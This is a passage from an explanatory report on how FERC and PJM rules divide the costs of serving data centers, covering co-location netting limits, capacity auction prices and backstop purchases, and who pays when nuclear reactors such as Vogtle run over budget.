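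FERC now limits netting to 50 MW at a single location, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). In the earlier example of a 300 MW data center with 200 MW of turbines, this raises the load subject to transmission charges from 100 MW to 250 MW. At $60,000 per megawatt, the annual bill rises from $6 million to $15 million. Generators used only for emergency backup don't count toward the limit.

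The owner can avoid the larger bill by giving up some of its right to draw power from the grid. The June order opened the new contract services to customers with on-site generators if they can control how much power they draw. It also exempts certain factories that use heat from their own power plants and whose production stops whenever those plants do.

Existing users get a three-year transition from December 2025, and those with contracts already in place can keep the old rules until the contracts end. This protects companies that invested under the old rules, but their neighbors may subsidize them for years. FERC has indicated that construction contracts may qualify, so some generators that weren't yet running in December 2025 could benefit.

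### Penalties and the start date

The contract services protect other customers only if data centers keep to their limits. FERC requires equipment that stops data centers from drawing more power than they have reserved. The first time this equipment malfunctions, PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days. A second malfunction ends the service, as does a second failure to obey an order to cut demand. PJM had proposed ending it after one failure. A customer that loses the service can still buy network service once the necessary upgrades are complete.

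Customers that use more power than they have reserved also pay a penalty, set at twice the firm rate and rising with repeated violations. By itself, the penalty would be a weak deterrent. If the base penalty is twice the hourly share of an annual rate of $60,000 per megawatt, a data center that took an extra 800 MW for an hour would owe about $11,000. Shutting down the same equipment would waste around $720,000. FERC acknowledged that penalties alone might not be enough, which is why the physical controls matter more. Money from the penalties will go to customers who stayed within their limits.

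PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029 because it has to include them in its capacity auctions and change its market software. FERC considered the matter urgent and ordered PJM to explain by August 17, 2026 whether any of them could begin sooner. The date is still in dispute. Wilson and colleagues note that PJM might start the interim and non-firm services first. PJM doesn't buy capacity for either, so the auctions are a weaker reason to delay them. Waiting until 2029 would make co-location much less appealing for a data center that could be ready in 2027.

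### Data centers connected to the shared grid

A data center that isn't co-located, including one that contracts to buy power from a distant reactor, may need network upgrades such as a second high-voltage line into the area. In PJM, other customers in the same zone also pay for the shared lines through their rates, and the cost of some larger projects is spread across the region.

Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, said that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC cites these comments in its June 2026 order on large loads. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed on more than $4 billion of connection costs for data centers from projects approved in 2024 alone. Neither figure measures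 how much other customers will end up paying for data centers, because data centers pay part of these costs through their own rates, and a new line can also serve other customers.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents households, gives a hypothetical example of how a data center and other customers would split the cost of new power lines in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*. A 200 MW data center needs $232 million of new transmission, and the owner of the lines must collect $36 million for it in the first year. The data center pays $21 million of that, and other customers pay the other $15 million, or 42 percent.

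That is about $1.2 million of new lines per megawatt, close to Buckeye's figure, so the hypothetical isn't obviously extreme. If Buckeye's $12 billion had proportionally the same first-year cost, it would add about $1.9 billion to PJM's annual transmission charges. That is about $28 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although data centers and other businesses would pay much of it. The Maryland office thinks its example understates the shift because it leaves out projects whose costs are spread across the whole region. A site with strong existing lines would need less construction.

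Vistra, which sells nuclear power to Meta, shares consumer advocates' concern. It told FERC that PJM's tariff doesn't explain how utilities decide which network upgrades a new customer needs, and that existing customers may be paying too much as a result.

### FERC's orders to six grid operators

On the day it issued the co-location order, FERC (2026) told six regional grid operators, including PJM, to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It asked them to explain how they study connection requests, prevent cost shifts, and treat co-located and flexible customers. They also had to say how they would study power plants built near large customers.

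FERC's order to PJM asks for a standard cost recovery agreement among PJM, the owner of the lines, and the customer that takes transmission service for the data center. According to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), the aim is to reduce the risk of shifting costs to other customers. The agreement must include a minimum financial contribution that accounts for the cost of running the existing grid and of upgrades built for the data center, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*. PJM must credit this money toward the cost of the lines to reduce what other customers owe.

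Some utilities already negotiate agreements of this kind. In March 2026 FERC approved five agreements between data center developers and Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago-area utility. They include financial security, guaranteed revenue and fees for leaving early, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Chang cautioned that agreements negotiated one at a time might not protect other customers well enough. Such agreements can also end in litigation. By August Microsoft and another company were disputing the terms for planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois, according to Howland (2026). State large-load tariffs set similar terms for retail customers, but they don't necessarily protect cooperatives and cities that buy transmission at wholesale.

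FERC cited the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, as a model. Its rules let a large customer connect quickly if it accepts that its service may be interrupted at times during the first several years, up to a maximum of seven, while it arranges firm supply. They also speed up approval of power plants that serve a large customer no more than two substations away. A reactor and a data center that close together could get some of the benefits of co-location without a private line between them.

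### What the advocates say is missing

The advocates from five states who objected in July argue that FERC made cost shifts easier to see but didn't stop them. FERC expects that better information will let each state assign the costs as it sees fit. But PJM's rules determine how much each utility owes, and a state can't change those rules. If growth in Virginia raises a Maryland utility's transmission bill, Maryland's regulators can divide the increase among Maryland customers but can't shift it to Virginia.

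The objection is strong for lines whose costs are shared across state borders. It is weaker for a line that serves one campus, because the money could be collected directly through the cost recovery agreement. The agreement's effect depends on details that FERC left open, including which costs it covers and how quickly the payments reach other customers. The Maryland office asked FERC to clarify both.

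FERC has a practical reason for caution. A power line built because of one data center may serve people in several states for 40 years, and they would get it for free if the data center paid the whole cost. PJM's current formula has the opposite problem, because it charges people according to their demand even when they did nothing to make the line necessary.

### The operators' replies

FERC extended the deadline for the operators' replies to mid-November 2026. Five of them had submitted plans by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). New York's operator said in July that it was aiming for around March 2027 for its own reforms, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

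PJM wants to study new power plants and large customers in a single review, which would cut the expected time from two years to one. It would also ask for proof of readiness and money earlier, to discourage speculative projects, and create new transmission services for large customers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

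Studying plants and customers together could reduce the cost of the grid, because a generator near a data center may make some new lines unnecessary. But Miller (2026), director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy power, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would create a "mega queue" that slows both new power plants and new customers. A shared review could be slower if one withdrawn project forced PJM to redo its calculations for many others, though the earlier financial requirements should reduce withdrawals.

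The plan must also stay within what FERC considers its own authority. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal, partly because the proposal's rules for cutting off large customers without matching generation intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Opponents and supporters of the November plans have until about December 15 to respond, according to the energy research group RMI, and FERC has not yet ruled on them.

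## Who pays for the generating capacity data centers need

Transmission charges in PJM rose 5 percent per megawatt-hour in 2025, while capacity charges more than tripled, from $3.61 to $13.09 per megawatt-hour, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). PJM's total wholesale bill grew from $43.5 billion to $67 billion. Energy accounted for more of that increase than capacity did, partly because natural gas cost more. But the rise in capacity charges is harder to justify to the people paying it, because nearly all the money goes to power plants that were already running.

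### How a forecast becomes a price

PJM's target for each auction is its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve, but the amount it buys also depends on the price. PJM draws up a demand curve in advance that sets the most it will pay at each level of supply. In the curve that Lahvis and colleagues illustrate, PJM pays its maximum price if it can buy 99 percent of the target or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent.

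Suppose the target is 100,000 MW, the maximum price is $400 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity for one day), and power plants offer 101,500 MW at low prices. The price comes out at $200, and customers pay $7.4 billion for the year. Then PJM adds new data centers to its forecast, which raises the target by 2,525 MW. The same plants now cover only 99 percent of it, so the price doubles to $400 and the total to $14.8 billion. The data centers make up about 2.5 percent of demand and pay about $365 million. Everyone else pays about $7 billion more for the same plants.

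In principle, the high price attracts new plants, which bring the price back down. But PJM held its latest auction only about 23 months ahead, not the intended three years, which was roughly how long it once took to build a gas plant.

### The prices since 2024

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought (MW) | Total | Market monitor's estimate of the part due to data centers |
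|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 147,479 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 135,684 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 134,205 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 134,478 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 138,318 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). For the latest auction, 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt per day for 365 days is $16.4 billion. The same calculation understates the total for the first two years, when some areas paid more than the regional price shown. At $325, a supplier pays about $237 a year for a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, compared with $21 at the 2024–25 price.

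Very little of this money pays for new power plants. The latest auction bought 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, or 0.4 percent of the total. Nuclear plants account for about 30,700 MW of PJM's capacity for that year. If all of it earned the auction price, their owners would receive about $3.6 billion, compared with about $320 million at the 2024–25 price. So owners who sell reactor output to technology companies also gain from the shortage that data centers make worse.

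### Auctions rerun without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, measures how much data centers add to the cost of each auction by recalculating the total with the same supplier offers but without data centers in the demand forecast. Data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the latest auction, and $29.4 billion to the $63.6 billion cost of the last four, according to Utility Dive. The table's figures for 2025 and 2026 follow from percentages in the monitor's reports that Lahvis and colleagues cite. In the auction for 2026–27, data centers raised the total cost by 82 percent but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7 percent.

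Most of these data centers didn't exist when PJM held the auctions. Its forecast for 2027–28 included 17,071 MW of data center demand, of which 13,018 MW was growth beyond existing demand. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributes $6.2 billion of its $6.5 billion estimate for that year to data centers that had not yet been built. Over the first three of the four auctions, forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total. PJM can adjust its purchases in smaller auctions closer to the year, but these don't change the price it has already agreed to pay for the rest.

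Other customers will pay less than the monitor's estimate, because data centers pay capacity charges too. The 17,071 MW was about a tenth of the peak demand that PJM forecast for 2027–28. If all of that demand appears, data centers will pay about $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers will pay about $4.8 billion more than they would have without data centers. If only part of it appears, other customers will pay more than that $4.8 billion.

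The method assumes that suppliers would have made the same offers without data centers. If capacity had stayed as cheap as it was in 2024–25, some owners would probably have closed plants they have kept open, which would have raised the price somewhat. The estimates are therefore better evidence about the next few years than about what capacity would have cost in the long run.

PJM was also so short of capacity that removing any one data center from its forecast would not have changed the price. By a rough calculation from the demand curve, PJM would have had to remove nearly 9 GW of data centers from its 2028–29 forecast to bring the price below $325.

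### What the price cap hides

The price has hit its cap in each of the last three auctions. PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on the cap and a price floor, and PJM later extended both to four auctions in all, including the next one. In the latest auction, the cap was $325 and the floor was $175.

PJM estimates that without its price limits, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, with prices of about $555 per megawatt-day in most of the region and $777 around Chicago. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. PJM's market monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the auction for 2026–27, according to Utility Dive, and $9.9 billion in the next one.

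PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment. Its simulation can't show whether this cap does, because it uses the offers that suppliers made under the cap. If investors expected a price of $555 to last, they might build plants that nobody offered this time. But developers would still need turbines and a grid connection, and until they got them, customers would pay the higher price mostly to existing plants.

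The cap also makes the effect of data centers look smaller. The monitor attributes 40 percent of the cost of the 2027–28 auction to them. Its reruns imply that, without the cap and floor, data centers would have accounted for about $19 billion of $26 billion, or nearly three-quarters. So the falling percentages in the table don't mean that data centers are affecting the market less.

The cap also does not relieve the shortage. The latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW below its target, with a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of 20 percent. PJM says the shortfall will not necessarily cause blackouts but will make the grid riskier to run.

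### Customers who pay less than the auction price

Customers will pay less than $16.4 billion because some buyers have their own plants or long-term contracts, as PJM (2026) pointed out. Suppose a utility needs 10,000 MW of capacity and owns plants that supply 8,000 MW. At $325 it pays $1.19 billion for its customers' capacity and receives $950 million for its plants. Its customers pay the auction price for only the remaining 2,000 MW, or about $240 million. They still pay for the utility's plants, but at a cost the state approves.

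This protects many customers in Virginia better than customers in New Jersey, a market state. A technology company may also be less exposed to the next auction than the households near its data center if its contract with a reactor's owner includes capacity at a fixed price.

### Plant closures, slow connections and PJM's rules

Other explanations of the high prices concern supply. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which sells no power, published a study by the consulting firm Synapse of two plants near Baltimore, Brandon Shores and Wagner. Their owner, Talen, planned to close them, but the local grid still needed them to stay reliable. The plants could supply about 2,000 MW, less than 1.5 percent of what the 2025–26 auction bought, but they took no part in it. The office's *FERC and PJM Issues* puts the benefit of their absence to power plant owners across PJM at more than $5 billion,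 including $360 million for Talen.

This estimate overlaps with the monitor's $9.3 billion for data centers in the same auction, because the market was so tight that either more supply or less demand would have lowered the price sharply. Added together, the two estimates would leave less than $500 million for everything else, when the previous auction had cost $2.2 billion. PJM has since changed the rule, and now enters certain plants that must stay open for reliability at a price of zero and credits their revenue to customers. The latest price still reached the cap, so the omission of these two plants can't explain why prices have stayed high. Closures across the region matter more, since about 15 GW of generation has retired in PJM since 2022, according to Power Magazine.

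Environmental groups blame PJM for the slow arrival of new plants. NRDC argues in *Trump Wants PJM to Give the Gas Industry a Multibillion Gift* that years of delay in PJM's connection queue restricted supply and that PJM planned its power lines poorly. NRDC campaigns for renewable energy, and many of the delayed projects were solar and wind farms. But gas projects were delayed too. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found new ones took an average of 7.4 years to get from an application to a connection agreement.

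PJM has reformed the process, and developers entered 811 projects totaling about 220 GW in the first round under the new rules. Most will probably never be built, as with earlier applications, but the number suggests developers do want to build in PJM.

PJM attributes the 2027–28 shortfall to the surge in data centers and "the realities of global supply chain friction." PJM runs the connection queue, so it has a reason to stress causes outside its control. Its account and NRDC's can both be right, since a developer that waits years for a connection may then have to wait for a turbine. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that PJM has hired to produce an independent demand forecast, lists growing demand, plant retirements and few new plants as causes.

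The market monitor also disputes how PJM sets its target. PJM raised its reserve from 17.7 percent for 2024–25 to 20 percent for 2027–28, partly because plants failed in the winter storms of 2014 and 2022. The monitor thinks those failures are a poor guide to the future, because PJM now starts plants earlier when it expects severe weather. PJM replies that nobody has shown that the problem is solved. Each percentage point of reserve adds about 1,300 MW to the target, so returning to 17.7 percent would have removed less than half of the latest shortfall.

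Lahvis and colleagues, writing for New Jersey's utility regulator, emphasize that a plant that runs for 30 years gets a guaranteed capacity price for only one year at a time, while demand forecasts and auction rules keep changing. They conclude that a high price alone may not persuade anyone to build.

These accounts help explain why supply didn't keep up. They are less convincing as a complete alternative to the monitor's explanation, because PJM's queue was already slow when capacity cost $28.92. Slow construction did little harm to customers while demand was nearly flat, but it became very expensive once PJM's planners added thousands of megawatts of data centers to the forecast.

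### Retail rates across the states

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, average retail electricity prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where demand grew most. In the statistical model they used to separate the effect of demand from other influences, a 10 percent increase in demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly 5 percent of the national average. This fits the utilities' argument that large customers help pay fixed costs.

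The study period ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Capacity made up 5.4 percent of PJM's wholesale costs from January to May that year and 22.2 percent from June to December. Many states also had spare plants and lines between 2019 and 2024, so new demand was cheap to serve.

Comparing states is also a poor way to detect price increases caused by demand in other states. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, and the capacity price for its utilities rose from about $53 per megawatt-day in the auction for 2024–25 to $334 in the auction for 2027–28. Much of the demand behind that increase is in Virginia and Ohio. Because New Jersey had rising prices but little demand growth of its own, a comparison of states would count it as evidence that growth keeps prices down.

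Average prices can also mislead because they depend on the mix of customers. Suppose households in a state buy 60 units of electricity at 15 cents each and businesses buy 40 at 10 cents, for an average of 13 cents. If a data center then buys 20 units at 7 cents, the average falls to 12 cents, although no existing customer pays less. Large customers usually pay lower rates, partly because they don't use the local wires, so some of the drop in a state's average price may come from adding large customers.

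Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that data centers were paying the cost of serving them under the rates at the time. It also expected their growth to raise the cost of power plants and transmission for everyone, with a typical Dominion household paying $14 to $37 more a month in 2040, before inflation.

### A separate auction

The market monitor proposes a separate auction for data centers without their own generation, in which PJM would buy capacity under 15-year contracts. These contracts would give power plant developers the long commitment that the main auction lacks.

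In the earlier example, 2,525 MW of new data centers raised the total cost of capacity by $7.4 billion a year. If PJM instead bought that much new capacity separately at $1,000 per megawatt-day, five times the original market price, the total would rise by only about $920 million a year. The data centers would pay all of that, and the price for everyone else would stay at $200. This is two and a half times what the data centers would pay under the present system, but they would get plants built for them.

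PJM's board objects that removing data centers from the auction could reduce the amount of capacity bought and make the grid less reliable. This is a serious problem in the years before the new plants open, when data centers would draw on the same supply as everyone else. The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a group of state legislators, therefore asks PJM to adopt three measures together. PJM would leave large customers out of the auction until they bring new capacity, cut them off before others in a shortage, and not buy capacity for them on other customers' behalf. PJM has adopted only parts of this proposal.

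### PJM's backstop purchase

PJM chose to keep data centers in the main auction and make a one-time extra purchase of capacity, which it calls a reliability backstop. It planned to buy 6,831 MW, the whole shortfall from its latest auction. This lets PJM pay a high price to the extra plants alone. At $555, PJM's estimate of the auction price without a cap, the purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year, compared with $13.3 billion for lifting the cap.

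The difficulty is deciding who pays the $1.4 billion. In May, PJM's board urged states to set rules that would protect existing customers. Without such rules, it said, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned," according to Utility Dive. On July 31, PJM asked FERC to approve the plan. Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* reports that the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to reject it, and asked Maryland's utility regulator to protect customers if FERC did not. The office objected that much of the projected demand came from data centers that might never be built. NRDC supports, in principle, a backstop paid for by the companies that need the power, but criticizes PJM's version as a gift to the gas industry.

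PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how it divided the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. In early October, the US Energy Department argued in a rare filing at FERC that PJM should be able to track whether each data center opens, is scaled back, is delayed or is canceled. PJM could then charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it, as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The filing doesn't bind PJM or FERC, but PJM could hardly assign costs to the right customers without tracking these projects in some way.

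PJM filed a revised plan on October 29. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026), PJM changed the three things FERC had criticized, largely as FERC had suggested, and would open bidding on March 1, 2027 and announce the winners on May 10.

By then, utilities had lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might now need to buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original amount (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At $555 per megawatt-day, that would cost about $130 million a year. The delay may therefore have saved customers from paying for several thousand unneeded megawatts. But the new forecasts may be too low, since a utility that might have to pay for the capacity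 bought on its forecast has a reason to be cautious.

### New generation or curtailment

PJM could also cover a shortage by reducing demand. If a data center agrees to stop drawing power when the grid is short, PJM doesn't have to buy capacity for it. The 2027–28 shortfall of about 6,500 MW would have disappeared if roughly 40 percent of the data center demand in that year's forecast had been interruptible.

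In July 2026, PJM's board proposed a plan called Connect and Manage alongside the backstop capacity auction. New data centers could join the grid without waiting for matching power plants, but those that brought no new generation would face power cuts before other customers. PJM had proposed an early version in 2025, called non-capacity-backed load, but dropped it after its members and other interested parties widely opposed it. ClearView Energy Partners said FERC's response to the two 2026 proposals would influence the timing of data centers and how costs and risks are divided (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

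The backstop plants will take years to build. In the meantime, PJM has lost its main means of making data centers without their own supply use less power, because FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan on October 9.

A data center can still choose interruptible transmission service under the co-location rules described earlier, and states can act on their own. New Jersey has passed a law that will begin assigning more of the costs and risks of serving data centers to the data centers themselves. But even if New Jersey made all its data centers interruptible, its households would still pay a capacity price set largely by demand in other states.

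### The dispute over the December auction

PJM scheduled its next auction, for the year starting in June 2029, for December 9, 2026. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel had asked PJM in August to prevent excessive prices in that auction. The office noted in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that PJM was introducing stricter checks on large new customers for its 2027 forecast. PJM usually finishes a new forecast in February, two months after the auction.

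On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction. The market monitor also wanted a delay, and both warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). The board refused. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date two years earlier and that such a late change would disrupt the market. She also called the price cap an important safeguard.

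The advocates, from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio, asked FERC on November 27 to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM's lawyers replied that FERC could not reasonably settle such a "sweeping change" in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. They also said uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other uncertainties PJM handles in its forecasts.

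That last argument is weak because few other forecasts could have cut the planned backstop purchase by up to 90 percent within a few months. PJM's argument about timing is stronger, though the advocates note that a delayed auction would still leave up to two and a half years before the capacity is needed, and that PJM held recent auctions closer to the year they covered.

A better forecast alone might not lower the price. The utilities' revisions cut the backstop by up to about 6,200 MW. By the same rough calculation, a cut of that size would have left the latest auction at its $325 cap, because PJM would still have been slightly short of its target. Customers would save much more if PJM moved most data centers into a separate auction. When the monitor reran the latest auction without any data centers, the average price was around $200, which would save about $6 billion in a year. So the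 advocates asked for a separate auction as well as a delay. They also warned FERC that once PJM has held the auction, it may be too late to rerun it or order refunds.

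## Who loses if a reactor runs over budget or a data center is never built

A mistaken forecast in a PJM auction costs customers money for one year. A reactor or power line takes decades to pay off, so the loss lasts much longer if the reactor goes over budget or the data center that needed the line never opens. Who covers a reactor's overrun depends on who agreed to pay for construction, and who covers an unneeded line depends on what the data center's owner promised before the utility started building.

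### What Vogtle cost

When construction of two reactors at Georgia's Plant Vogtle began in 2009, their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. The second reactor opened in 2024, and the final cost was $36.8 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. Nobody had built the Westinghouse design, the AP1000, in the United States before. The builders ran into wiring problems, faulty components and defects in parts made off site. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and the owners took over construction.

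Georgia Power, a regulated utility, owns 45.7 percent of the reactors. Early on, state regulators approved $4.418 billion for its construction costs, excluding financing, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023). After Westinghouse's bankruptcy, they accepted a forecast of $7.3 billion, and in December 2023 they let the company charge customers for $7.562 billion, about $3.1 billion more than the early approval. The company's shareholders lost about $3 billion, the Associated Press reported.

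That apparently even split of the overrun leaves out what the delays cost customers. A change in Georgia law had let the company collect its financing costs from customers during construction, so each year of delay added another year of payments before the plant produced any power. The commission's staff estimated that the average household would pay $926 before the second reactor opened, about twice what it would have paid if the work had finished on time, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Once the reactors opened, two rate increases added about $14 a month to a typical household's bill.

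Shareholders paid as much as they did partly because regulators set conditions during the project. Georgia Power had to prove that any construction spending above $5.68 billion was justified, and it earned a lower return on its financing costs if it missed certain dates. In 2018 it agreed never to charge customers for $694 million of the overrun. The cooperatives and cities that own most of the rest of the plant had no outside shareholders to share such losses.

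Customers in South Carolina fared worse than those in Georgia, who at least got two working reactors. Two South Carolina utilities began building the same design at the V.C. Summer site and canceled the project in 2017, after it had cost the companies and their customers $9 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* (2025).

### The canceled project in Utah

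Small reactors were supposed to reduce this risk, because factories could make more of the parts and each unit would cost less. The first US project to test the idea ended before construction. NuScale, a reactor developer, planned to build six 77 MW units in Idaho for a group of Utah town utilities. It needed customers for 80 percent of the output by February 2024, Howland reported, and in November 2023 the two sides canceled the project because they did not expect to find enough. Costs had climbed 53 percent, according to Bloomberg's *First US Small Nuke Project Canceled After Costs Climb* (2023). The federal government had paid $232 million of a $1.4 billion award.

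The towns avoided a Vogtle-sized bill because they could refuse to sign up when the price rose, but that freedom also led to the project's cancellation. A developer can build only if somebody commits to buying the power or covering the cost, and whoever commits takes on some of the risk the towns avoided.

### Current estimates

Small reactors don't yet look cheaper per megawatt than large ones. Ontario's utility expects to spend C$20.9 billion (US$15.1 billion) on four at Darlington, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project*. The Tennessee Valley Authority's first, at Clinch River, could cost about $5.4 billion, according to ConstructConnect's *Tennessee Valley Authority Advances Plans to Build a Small Modular Reactor*. A company that withdrew from the bidding for the half-built large reactors at V.C. Summer estimated that finishing them would cost $20–30 billion, S&P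 Global (2025) reported.

| Project | Size | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, two large reactors (finished) | about 2,200 MW | $36.8 billion | about $16,700 |
| V.C. Summer, completing two large reactors | about 2,200 MW | $20–30 billion | $9,100–13,600 |
| Darlington, four small reactors | 1,200 MW | $15.1 billion | about $12,600 |
| Clinch River, one small reactor | 300 MW | $5.4 billion before interest and tax credits | $18,000 |

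The projects don't all count interest the same way, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) puts power from a new large reactor at $175–255 per MWh, up from $141–220 a year earlier. Its illustrative figures are $214 for small reactors and $71 for restarts. *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, puts a new reactor that opens in 2031 at only about $88 after tax credits. Tax credits explain only part of the gap, because Lazard's lowest figure with credits is still $129. Lazard bases its costs on Vogtle, and the EIA presumably expects the next reactors to cost much less to build.

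There is some reason to expect later reactors to cost less. Lazard cites industry experts who think Vogtle's second reactor cost about 30 percent less than the first. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* attributes much of the overrun to problems that would not recur, but adds that no utility, including Georgia Power, seems able to get past the "Vogtle sticker shock" and order another large reactor. A utility that believed the lower estimates might still hesitate, because its customers' money would be at risk if they were wrong.

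Borrowing costs affect the price of nuclear power nearly as much as construction costs do. In Lazard's model, the average price of power from a new large reactor falls from $215 to $182 per MWh if the after-tax cost of capital falls from 7.7 to 6.5 percent. Lenders charge more when they might not be repaid, so shifting the risk of an overrun to someone else also lowers the reactor's estimated cost.

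### Who pays for an overrun

Suppose a 1,000 MW reactor budgeted at $10 billion ends up costing $15 billion. Recovering the extra $5 billion over 40 years with an 8 percent return takes about $420 million a year, or $52 for each MWh the reactor produces. Who pays this depends on the arrangement.

If a technology company has agreed to buy the power at a fixed price, the reactor's owner pays for any overrun. This protects the buyer and other electricity customers as long as the owner can afford the loss. An owner that can't may ask for a higher price, stop building or go bankrupt. Westinghouse paid Vogtle's owners $3.7 billion to leave that project, and the owners and their customers paid the rest of the overrun. If the reactor is never finished, the buyer has to get its power elsewhere.

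Google's deal for the Duane Arnold restart in Iowa follows this pattern. It runs for 25 years, according to Proctor (2026), in *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*. Google's payments cover the cost of producing the power, and Iowa's electricity customers pay nothing toward what Google buys, according to Blackridge Research's *NextEra Energy and Google Partner to Restart Iowa's Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*. That could mean a fixed price that NextEra, the plant's owner, expects to be enough, in which case NextEra would pay for an overrun, or a price that follows the actual cost, in which case Google would. Microsoft's contract for the restart at Three Mile Island also leaves construction to the plant's owner, Constellation.

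If a regulated utility owns the reactor, its customers pay the extra $420 million a year, except any part the state commission refuses to let the utility charge them. Spread over as many customers as Georgia Power has, that is about $155 each a year. The commission's power to refuse is limited in practice, because the utility has spent billions by the time the overrun is obvious. If it stops building, customers may pay for a reactor that never runs, as they did in South Carolina.

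A technology company can also invest its own money in a reactor, in which case it shares any overrun up to the amount it has agreed to invest. If the cost of the Cascade plant in Washington State doubled, for example, Amazon could give up its option to buy the power and lose only what it had spent on early work. The public agency developing the plant would then have to find the money elsewhere.

The plan for V.C. Summer gives private investors more of the risk. If Brookfield, an investment company, decides to finish the reactors, it would pay the state-owned utility Santee Cooper $2.7 billion, and Santee Cooper would receive a target share of 25 percent in them. The utility's chief executive, Jimmy Staton, told S&P Global that there was "essentially no risk" because private companies would absorb it. But Santee Cooper's share could change with the final cost. If it fell to 20 percent, the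 utility would have about 110 MW less power for its customers, who could therefore lose out even if they paid nothing toward construction.

### Federal loans

In September 2026 the US Department of Energy closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion to NextEra to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026). It was the department's largest loan for a restart, exceeding the $1.5 billion for Palisades in Michigan and the $1 billion for Three Mile Island (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra's Duane Arnold restart*, 2026).

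If the restart costs more than NextEra expects, the company has to find the extra money itself and still owes the government the same amount on its loan. Taxpayers lose only if the borrower defaults and the government can't recover the debt. By taking that risk, the government makes the project cheaper. If the government's interest rate were 1.5 percentage points lower than a commercial lender's, NextEra would save about $28 million in the first year, or nearly $6 per MWh. The saving goes to NextEra or Google, depending on how they set the price.

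The Energy Department's loan office has had a default rate of 3.3 percent after recoveries, according to *Trump DOE gives Microsoft partner $1B loan to restart Three Mile Island*. At that rate, taxpayers would lose about $145 million on the three restart loans, which total $4.4 billion. But an average from many loans is a poor guide to three large ones, because a single failure could cost taxpayers several times as much.

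Utility Dive asked the department how the Duane Arnold loan fits with the White House pledge to protect ratepayers and got no immediate reply. The pledge concerns electricity bills, so the loan doesn't conflict with its wording. But taxpayers share the risk of a plant whose main customer, Google, could easily afford to bear it.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

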